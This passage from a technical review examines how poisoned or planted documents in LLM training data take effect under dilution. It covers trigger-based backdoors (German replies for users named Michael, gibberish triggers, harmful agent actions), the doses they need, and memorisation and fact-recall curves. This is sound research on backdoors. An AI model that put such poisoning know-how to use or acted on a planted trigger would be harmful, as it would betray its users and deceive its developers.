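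The study is often cited for its percentage, and its extrapolation to a larger model also relies on the share. TechSpot quotes an estimate that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times as large. If the count determined the effect, 2,000 articles would still be enough. Because the estimate assumes that the share determines the effect, it is not evidence for that hypothesis.

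For misinformation, what a model learns could also depend on a third quantity, the false articles' share of all text about vaccines, rather than their number or their share of the whole corpus. This is possible because a corpus also contains a great deal of accurate text about vaccines, which directly contradicts the false articles. Adding a trillion tokens of computer code would leave that share unchanged, while adding as much general web text would lower it, because some of the new pages would discuss vaccines. To test this, researchers would have to add related and unrelated clean text separately.

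### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* includes such a comparison for a different kind of behaviour, and found that related clean text had a surprising effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model, on lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer only in German, wrote the 5,000 poisoned lists in reply to users called Michael. The original model, without that instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The poisoned lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can acquire a trait from data like this when another copy of itself wrote the data, a phenomenon called subliminal learning.

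After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered everyday questions in German, even when the user was called Michael. German answers to Michael became more common as the team added clean lists, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 of them. Users with other names still got no German answers.

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned lists explains this result on its own. The number stayed at 5,000 throughout, so the effect should not have changed if only the number mattered. If only the share mattered, the effect should have weakened as the share fell from 100% to 4.8%. The extra training steps did not cause the result either, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. A shortage of poisoned data doesn't explain it, since 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced more than 4.0% German.

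With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate averaged only 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked when 35% were, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for where the peak lies.

The researchers attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the examples don't show whether German goes with the name or the task. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the model, and associating German with the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much larger part of each example than the name. The model then answers an everyday question from Michael in English, because the question doesn't involve a number list. The clean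 lists contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

If this account is right, clean data should help only if it resembles the poisoned data. As predicted, German answers fell to 0% when the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. Replacing half of them reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers, so the kind of clean data mattered as well as the amount.

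A simple regression model puts the argument into a formula:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations containing the trigger. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c are the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The model associates the trait with the task more easily, so a is much smaller than c.

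For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is then about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is still about 0.03, because adding poisoned examples does not remove the ambiguity.

The formula also suggests how this result and the near-constant count could both be true. Once there is plenty of matched clean data, the last term almost disappears, so L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, n_p, and adding more clean data has hardly any effect. A pretraining corpus contains vast amounts of text without the trigger, so it may already provide all the contrast needed for a backdoor. In one fine-tuning result that fits this pattern, the highest rate in each run with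 1,500 poisoned lists stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data the team tried, up to 400,000 lists.

With fewer poisoned lists, dilution did weaken the poisoning. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behavior, and 400 produced no German at all. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000. The formula cannot account for this decline. The researchers connect it to the number of poisoned lists in each batch, because learning became unreliable when that number averaged less than one. Every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 lists gave 0%, even though smaller batches meant more training steps, while some runs with batches of 128 or 256 reached 24% to 30%.

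That dependence makes it hard to apply the result to pretraining, where survivors are much sparser than one per batch. Souly and colleagues found nearly the reverse for their language-switching backdoor, which needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained more of them. The experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* used only fine-tuning, mostly of two small models, but one resembled pretraining in using each example only once. A single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1 million clean lists gave 84.0%, compared with 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs that made ten passes over a tenth of the data. Repeated and fresh examples had similar effects when the number of exposures was the same.

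The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which users named Michael asked for a bird and received an obsolete 19th-century name. Adding 20,000 clean examples that gave names still in use raised the share of Michael's unrelated questions answered in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. Both percentages are probably too high because the model that judged the answers was lenient, but the increase is large.

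In a small image classifier, clean training data helped a trigger work on digits that had never been poisoned, but it was not needed for the poisoned digits. The team fine-tuned the classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner as the trigger and the false label 7. The classifier then answered 7 for nearly all new patched pictures of those digits, whether or not the training data included clean pictures. For patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it answered 7 only 9.8% of the time without clean pictures, and 60.5% of the time when the team added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4.

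### What sets the dose

Four of these studies happened to test similar amounts of poisoned text, between about 400,000 and 1 million tokens in corpora of 52 to 260 billion tokens, but the effects were very different.

| Behaviour | Study | Poisoned tokens | Corpus (tokens) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | 260 billion | Clear success at the end of pretraining |
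| Preference for a company | Graf and colleagues | 520,000 | 52 billion | 11.2 points, or 2.3 after instruction tuning |
| Vaccine misinformation | Alber and colleagues | 1 million | 100 billion | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Harmful action by an agent | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 500,000 | 100 billion | 1.4% of requests after post-training |

The effects are in different units and the models differed in size, so the table cannot rank the behaviours exactly. It does show that no single number of documents or tokens is enough for every behaviour.

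How much the test situation differs from the poisoned text seems to matter most. Souly and colleagues tested whether the model produced gibberish after the same trigger in ordinary text, which is close to what it had seen in training. An agent, by contrast, has to apply what it learned from documents in a conversation about commands, and the classifier had to extend its rule to new digits. In these two cases, a dose that could have taught the association may still have been too small or too ambiguous for the model to apply it elsewhere.

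The amount of opposing text probably matters too. A corpus contains far more text that contradicts false medical claims than text that counteracts a backdoor, so adding related text should weaken the false claims most, although none of these studies tested that directly. Later training can also raise the dose required, as it did for the preferences.

Hazardous knowledge does not fully match any of these categories. It has no trigger, and because it is mostly true, other text in the corpus is more likely to support it than to contradict it. Unlike poisoned documents, the surviving hazardous documents do not all teach the same thing. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence about how many surviving documents a model would need to learn hazardous knowledge, even if adding unrelated text does make little difference.

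## Experiments that dilute facts and passages in other text

The share matters much more when researchers dilute facts and passages than when they dilute a backdoor. They either plant the same text in corpora of different sizes and compare how well the models remember it, or mix a large set of invented biographies into web text and vary the proportions.

### The same passages in a larger corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. The smaller corpus was a subset of the larger. The team inserted the same book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions into both corpora. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed 7,540 matching documents from the original corpus to keep these counts accurate. The inserted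 copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

Among models of the same size, only the amount of other text changed. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly all the tests. The strict count hypothesis is therefore wrong for text of this kind.

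Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they advise developers to dilute sensitive data by training on more text. Their result supports the direction of this claim but doesn't establish that the number of copies needed for a given effect grows in proportion to the corpus. Under the share hypothesis, 80 copies in the larger corpus should have the same effect as 16 in the smaller. But memorisation at equal numbers of copies would also be weaker in the larger corpus if 30 copies there matched 16 in the smaller.

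How many copies a model needs to learn a text also depends on how learning is tested. In the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to identify a missing personal detail almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but a stricter test of word-for-word recall showed no difference until the passage appeared 16 times.

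Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how fast the effect disappears. They planted questions from seven benchmarks, with the answers, at random positions in web text, and repeated each question between 4 and 144 times. They then compared the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on 10,000 similar questions held out of training. For a model of 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the corpus was twice the compute-optimal size, or about 5 billion tokens. At 15 times the compute-optimal size, or about 37 billion tokens, they detected no gain.

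This is roughly what the share hypothesis predicts. Twelve copies in 37 billion tokens is the same share as 1.6 copies in 5 billion, and in the team's preliminary runs a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within their margin of error.

Another of their runs gives a rough lower limit on the strength of dilution. In a corpus of 7 billion tokens, 4 copies gave the same small model a gain of 5 points, but 12 copies in 37 billion tokens gave no detectable gain. So the number of copies needed for a 5-point gain more than tripled while the corpus grew 5.3-fold. If n\* grows as T to the power α, then α was above about 0.66. For the gibberish backdoor in the 600-million-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, 0.66 was the highest value consistent with the results.

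### How a larger model hides dilution

Bordt and colleagues also trained four models on compute-optimal corpora, so larger models had larger corpora. The table shows the gain in percentage points on the planted questions, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
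| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

Each question's share of the corpus fell about 13-fold from the first row to the last, yet the gain from 4 copies rose and then levelled off. The gains for questions with 144 copies shrank only because every model already answered about 96% of them correctly, while accuracy on the withheld questions kept improving.

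The share matters too, although this table alone makes it look irrelevant. In the same study, dilution eliminated the effect of 12 copies when the model stayed the same size. Larger models compensated for the dilution. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, 4 copies produced a gain of 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

Souly and colleagues' main poisoning series was also compute-optimal, so their case against dilution depends on the runs that kept model size fixed.

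### How a fact builds up and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) investigated why extra text weakens learning. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and added 120 invented passages, such as an account of a government on Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, and 40 appeared once. Repeats were 100 training steps apart, or about 420 million tokens. After every step, the team measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about each passage.

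Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately, but the probability then fell as the model trained on other text. The model learned a fact when the next exposure came before the gain from the previous one had disappeared. Checkpoints that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained about as much from each exposure as those that had processed 170 billion. Souly and colleagues also found that earlier clean training did not make their backdoor harder to learn in the Pythia checkpoints. So dilution seems to come from the text that follows a document.

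The loss was roughly logarithmic. Let R be the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. Between two times t₁ and t₂,

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* was between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the type of question. When *a* is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

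*Deep Ignorance* used training steps of the same size, so the curve that Chang and colleagues fitted gives an estimate for the earlier example of 500 documents spread through that run. Those documents would be 240 steps apart on average, or 2,400 in a corpus ten times larger. On the curve for exact repeats in the middle checkpoint, about half the gain remains after 240 steps and a quarter after 2,400. By this estimate, a tenfold dilution would halve what is left when the next document arrives, an effect between those expected under the two hypotheses. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the team measured the decay after ten exposures close together and followed it for roughly 1,500 steps.

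Chang and colleagues also extended the curves to the point where the whole gain would be gone. This would take between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 13 to 135 billion for the two later checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. They suggest that there is a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. The average gap is the corpus size divided by the number of exposures, so a maximum gap is equivalent to a minimum share of the corpus.

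That would make the share hypothesis right in principle, but the minimum share could be extremely low. A maximum gap of 100 billion tokens between exposures would require only ten exposures per trillion tokens. Passing that minimum would not be enough for the model to learn the fact, because it would lose almost all of each gain before the next exposure. The estimates are also extrapolations, since the team observed forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens. They depend on the training procedure too. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated time to complete loss fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens.

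Bordt and colleagues tracked forgetting for longer. They placed all copies of their benchmark questions within one stretch of 2.5 billion tokens, then continued training the 124-million-parameter model on new text. After another 12.5 billion tokens, the model was no more accurate on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When the team instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the effect remained, so repeating old text dilutes a document less thoroughly than adding new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and again found that the effect faded substantially. A statistically significant gain from 144 copies remained, though the researchers suspect it came from differences between the groups of questions.

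Larger models forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into OLMo-7B's training data four times each, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 25,000 further steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo followed almost the same curve in 1/5.9 as many tokens, and it is smaller by the same factor. If forgetting slows in proportion to model size, that would explain why the compute-optimal models showed no loss from dilution, since their corpora grew in the same proportion.

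When a document appears in training also affects whether the model memorises it. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Forgetting can explain this difference, but the count and share over the whole run cannot. Documents in a well-shuffled corpus are spread across the whole run, so their average position is about the same whatever the size of the corpus.

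Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. An update made at step t₁ still contributes to the parameters at step t₂, but only after multiplication by

(1 − γλ) for every step in between,

where γ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the weight-decay setting. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot faster than this product shrank. They then calculated the product for two large training runs and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These figures come from the training settings alone, without any test of what the models remember. If a model retains only a window of fixed length, the number of documents inside that window depends on their share of the corpus.

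### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues tested much higher doses. Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the model had to complete a sentence with the exact value. Random guessing would score 0.44%. They trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens with different proportions of biographies, using three random seeds for each.

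| Mixing ratio r | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The model learned almost nothing until biographies made up about 30% of the training tokens. These ratios are far larger than the shares in the poisoning experiments, but each covers 320,000 people. At a ratio of 0.2, each person's biography made up only about 0.00006% of the tokens, less than half the share of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest corpus of Souly and colleagues.

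With the total number of tokens fixed, a higher ratio also means more exposures to each biography, so this series alone does not separate the effect of the count from that of the share, but other runs with the same model do. The exposure counts in the next table are estimates based on biographies of about 100 tokens.

| Mixing ratio r | Total tokens | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
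| 0.8 | 16 billion | 400 | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | 400 | 39.7% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

Across the first three rows, each biography appeared the same number of times in training, and only the amount of web text increased. Accuracy fell from 87% to chance, which is the clearest evidence against the count hypothesis in any of these experiments. The last row is equally strong evidence against it, because nearly eight times as many exposures at the same mixing ratio produced no measurable learning.

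The share was not all that mattered, however, because longer training did raise accuracy at higher mixing ratios. Gu and colleagues measured how many training steps a model needed to reach a target accuracy. As r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, this number grew linearly with 1 ÷ r. If it had been strictly proportional to 1 ÷ r, the model would have needed the same number of exposures at each ratio, as the count hypothesis predicts. The number of exposures needed must have varied somewhat, since 400 exposures achieved much more at 0.8 than at 0.4. Below 0.4, the number of steps rose far more steeply. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

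Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to competition for the model's limited capacity. Forgetting between exposures is probably not the main cause of the failure at 0.2, because the model saw each biography about once every 160 million tokens. In Chang and colleagues' estimates, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo took at least 13 billion tokens to lose everything it had gained from seeing a text. Even if a model one-seventeenth the size forgot 17 times faster, it would still have some of the gain left when it next saw the same biography.

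The threshold followed the same general pattern with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, three learning rates, and two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. A similar threshold appeared for a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. The models saw too few examples to have memorised the answers, so dilution can also prevent a small model from learning a procedure.

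### Learning more from fewer biographies

Discarding biographies at random sometimes increased the number that a model learned. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, with r fixed at 0.2, and cut the original set of 1.28 million biographies by different amounts. The accuracies below are percentages of the original set, so a model trained on a quarter of the biographies could score little more than 25%.

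| Biographies kept | Exposures each | Share of each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.000016% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 0.000025% | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 0.000028% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 0.000031% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 0.000063% | 23.5% |

Because r stayed the same, the remaining biographies filled the space left by the discarded ones, so the model saw each one more often. Once the number of biographies had fallen to somewhere between 800,000 and 720,000, each appeared often enough to be worth storing, and the model learned about 70% of those it saw. Discarding more raised that proportion to 94% but left fewer biographies to learn.

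Using fewer biographies raises both the number of exposures to each one and its share of the training data. A longer run helps separate the two because it raises only the exposures. When the team trained the same model on all 1.28 million biographies for four times as long, it saw each one about 200 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. With 320,000 biographies, the model learned nearly all of them from 200 exposures each in a shorter run. Each biography had four times the share in this smaller set, although there was also less to learn.

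This does not mean that filtering hazardous documents helps a model learn the ones that remain, because Gu and colleagues kept the total quantity of biography text constant by repeating the remaining biographies. A developer who filters a corpus normally replaces the removed documents with other text or repeats the whole corpus slightly, so the share of each surviving document barely changes. The experiment more closely resembles filtering a specialised dataset and then repeating the remainder to fill its original place in the mixture.

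The results with real text are similar but less extreme. The team continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases, at r = 0.1. Discarding half of the biographies at random quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding very short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation worked even better. When the summaries amounted to 30% of the original dataset's tokens, the model learned about 20 times as many facts, although r had not changed.

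The short summaries show a weakness in measuring the share by tokens, because they raised the number of times the model saw each fact without giving biographies any more of the training text. A brief document that states a fact plainly may therefore teach more than its share of tokens suggests, and a long document that mentions the fact once may teach less.

### What the other text contains

The effect of dilution depends on both the kind and the amount of other text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies, similar to those of Gu and colleagues, to measure how much knowledge a model can store. They counted the knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Models trained only on biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit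 per parameter after 100.

By that measure, the 70-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues should have had ample room for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li put the content of a biography at about 48 bits, excluding the name, so 320,000 biographies contain roughly 15 million bits. A model of that size could store 70 million bits after 100 exposures if it had nothing else to learn. Its failure at low mixing ratios therefore supports the idea that web text took up the capacity.

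Allen-Zhu and Li then made biographies of the people of interest only one-eighth of the training tokens. The rest was "junk" biographies from a pool of 100 million other people. They kept the exposures to each useful biography at 100, so training took eight times as long. The amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell by a factor of about 20.

More exposures recovered most of the loss. The figures below compare each result with a model that had 100 exposures and no junk.

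| Exposures to useful biographies | Other seven-eighths of the data | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Biographies from 100 million people | 20 times less |
| 300 | Biographies from 100 million people | 3 times less |
| 600 | Biographies from 100 million people | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | Biographies from 100 million people | 1.3 times less |
| 100 | Biographies of 1,000 people, heavily repeated | No loss |

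Neither count alone nor share alone explains these results. At 100 exposures, adding junk cut the amount the model stored 20-fold, even though the count had not changed. Raising the count to 1,000 recovered most of that loss, even though the useful biographies had the same share in every run with junk. The model still stored slightly less than it did from 100 exposures in the undiluted data, so overcoming an eightfold dilution required more than ten times as many exposures.

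The last row shows that extra text can also be harmless. The model soon learned the 1,000 repeated people, and training on them afterwards did not slow its learning of the others. The model learned almost nothing from the pool of 100 million, because the average person in it appeared less than once, but the pool was still harmful. A real corpus contains both kinds of material, with well-known facts that are repeated constantly and product numbers that occur once. The amount of new, unpredictable information added to a corpus may therefore matter more than the number of tokens added.

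Marking the useful text reduced the damage. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to twofold, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. They compare the token to a website's name, from which a model can learn that the text is rich in knowledge. If the hazardous documents that survive a filter come mostly from one recognisable source, a model might learn them more easily than their share of the corpus implies, an advantage they would not have if they were scattered across many sources.

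### Why poisoning gives a different answer

A 600-million-parameter model learned to write gibberish from 250 poisoned documents scattered through its training data, while a 70-million-parameter model trained on biographies failed to learn a birthplace after 3,000 exposures. The experiments differ first in how much there was to learn. The poisoned documents all contained the same association, but the biographies contained more than a million separate facts, and a model gained little from learning any one of them.

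The main biography results from Gu and colleagues also come from small models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, for which 32 billion tokens is a long run. A small model that trains for a long time has more web text to learn and less space to store it, so it should show the effects of competition most strongly. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained those models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, far below the compute-optimal amount, and used much smaller sets of biographies.

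Exact recall is also a stricter test than the one used for gibberish. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues also saw a sudden change in the loss on biographies, and the loss would reflect partial learning.

In *Hubble*, whose largest models had 8 billion parameters, dilution weakened memorisation, probably because the models forgot more between copies. This result is harder to attribute to small models or overcrowded datasets. The inserted texts did not appear to compete much with one another. When Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one category of inserted text, the results matched those of the model that had received every category. Hazardous documents that survive a filter are more like *Hubble*'s varied passages than like 320,000 biographies in a uniform style or 250 documents that all teach one behaviour.

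The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. The from-scratch runs of Souly and colleagues did not rule out a moderate effect of dilution, and their tests of how fast a backdoor fades lasted only a few thousand steps. The OLMo-7B test lasted 25,000 steps, and a small part of the effect of the planted benchmark questions still remained at the end. If a backdoor fades as slowly as that effect did, the shorter tests would not have shown how much of it would eventually disappear.

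## Curves of factual recall against document frequency

Most of what a model knows comes from documents that researchers did not plant. To study this knowledge, researchers take a model with a public training corpus, count the documents that mention a real fact, and check whether the model recalls it. Repeating this for thousands of facts gives a curve of recall against document frequency. Such curves exist for models of up to 176 billion parameters, far larger than any in the dilution experiments. But nearly every curve is measured within a single corpus, where the count and the share rise together.

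### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known curves. The team took questions with short factual answers, such as the city where Dante was born, from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used an entity linker, a program that recognises mentions of people, places and things, to list the entities in each document across 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they then counted the "relevant documents", which contained both the main entity in the question and the entity in its answer, here Dante and Florence.

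A page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, the team read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. If the same proportions hold for rare facts, a count of 10 includes only three or four documents that state the answer.

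Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, but these simpler counts were worse predictors of accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy vanished among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The team discarded questions with no relevant documents, since a count of zero usually meant that the entity linker had made a mistake.

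### The original curve

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Each prompt contained four worked examples, and the answer had to match an accepted one exactly. The GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, showed the same pattern. Both families also showed it on Natural Questions.

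Larger models also answered more questions correctly. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points (a straight-line fit of accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count had an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and concluded that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.

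These scores are out of date. When the paper appeared, the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and newer ones know far more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when given the text that came before each fact. This was an easier test on different facts, so it doesn't directly refute the extrapolation. But a line fitted to one family of models, all trained on the same corpus, is a poor guide to what better data and longer training can achieve. Researchers still use the logarithmic pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on a similar relationship between parameters and stored facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, using 1,400 facts chosen to be hard to guess.

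### Removing the relevant documents

To test whether the correlation between document count and accuracy was causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, chose 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the model again.

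Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It fell little on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly. The small drop therefore doesn't show that a model learns nothing from a rare document.

The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, but the deletions also removed a great deal of other text about the same entities. They took out about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The team looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing these with questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the loss came from the shorter training. The experiment also cannot show whether the count or the share matters, because deleting every relevant document reduces both to zero.

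### Newer curves from open corpora

More recent studies use models whose developers publish the whole corpus, often with checkpoints from throughout training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on OLMo-7B and counted the documents in its corpus, Dolma, that contained both the subject and the answer. After about 1.7 trillion training tokens, the probability of a correct answer increased almost linearly with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93. The relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens but already strong after 125 billion.

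Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. This is weak evidence of a threshold, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate. For the same model, the best cut-off also varied by language, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. This is partly because a model can transfer knowledge from English to languages with the same script, and because names with the same spelling make the counts for those languages overlap.

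Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, reduced the problem of irrelevant documents. They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages, kept those containing the answer, and used another language model to check whether each passage really answered the question. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase, but it answered fewer than 1% of questions exactly, which left little to measure.

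*NanoKnow* also covers the questions that the earlier study discarded. When the search found no page that answered a question, a model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer only 0.8% of the time on one question set and 1.5% on the other. When the search found at least one such page, the rates were 19.6% and 11.4%. Guessing and inference from other facts therefore contributed little in this small model.

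Many studies of rare facts don't count documents. The PopQA benchmark, which Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, according to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026). Models do worse on less popular entities. Page views are convenient when the corpus is secret, but they measure readers' interest rather than what the model was trained on. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views did.

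### Why one corpus cannot settle the question

The count and the share are roughly proportional within one corpus, so the horizontal axis of any of these curves can show either one. On the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use, switching between them doesn't change the curve's shape.

A straight line through the two BLOOM figures makes this concrete:

accuracy ≈ 15 + 10 × log₁₀(count)

Suppose the line describes a corpus of 100 billion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each. The last two columns give the expected accuracy if adding unrelated text makes the corpus ten times larger while the relevant documents stay the same.

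| Relevant documents | Share of original corpus | Accuracy in original corpus | After dilution, count hypothesis | After dilution, share hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 55% | 55% | 45% |

The first three columns fit both hypotheses equally well. Only the diluted corpus separates them, and the gap there is only 10 points. With 100 questions per row, chance alone could move a score of 25% by about 8 points in either direction, so a convincing test would need many more questions.

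Researchers often label the horizontal axis as a count or a share without testing which one determines recall. Kandpal and colleagues argued that making a corpus five times larger would bring only small gains on rare facts. On the line above, multiplying every count by five raises recall by about 7 points. If the share determined recall, a larger corpus with the same composition would bring no gain. Because GPT-3's corpus is secret, the team also estimated its counts by scaling up counts from a smaller public corpus, which assumes that a fact has the same share in both.

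*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*, listed as *Beyond Scaling* (2025), appears at first to favour the share. Its researchers trained models of 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens and tested them, along with an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 12,468 facts. The number of passages containing both subject and object explained 68% to 75% of the variation in accuracy. A measure built from proportions explained more, 78% to 84%:

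I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log(P(s, o) ÷ (P(s) × P(o)))

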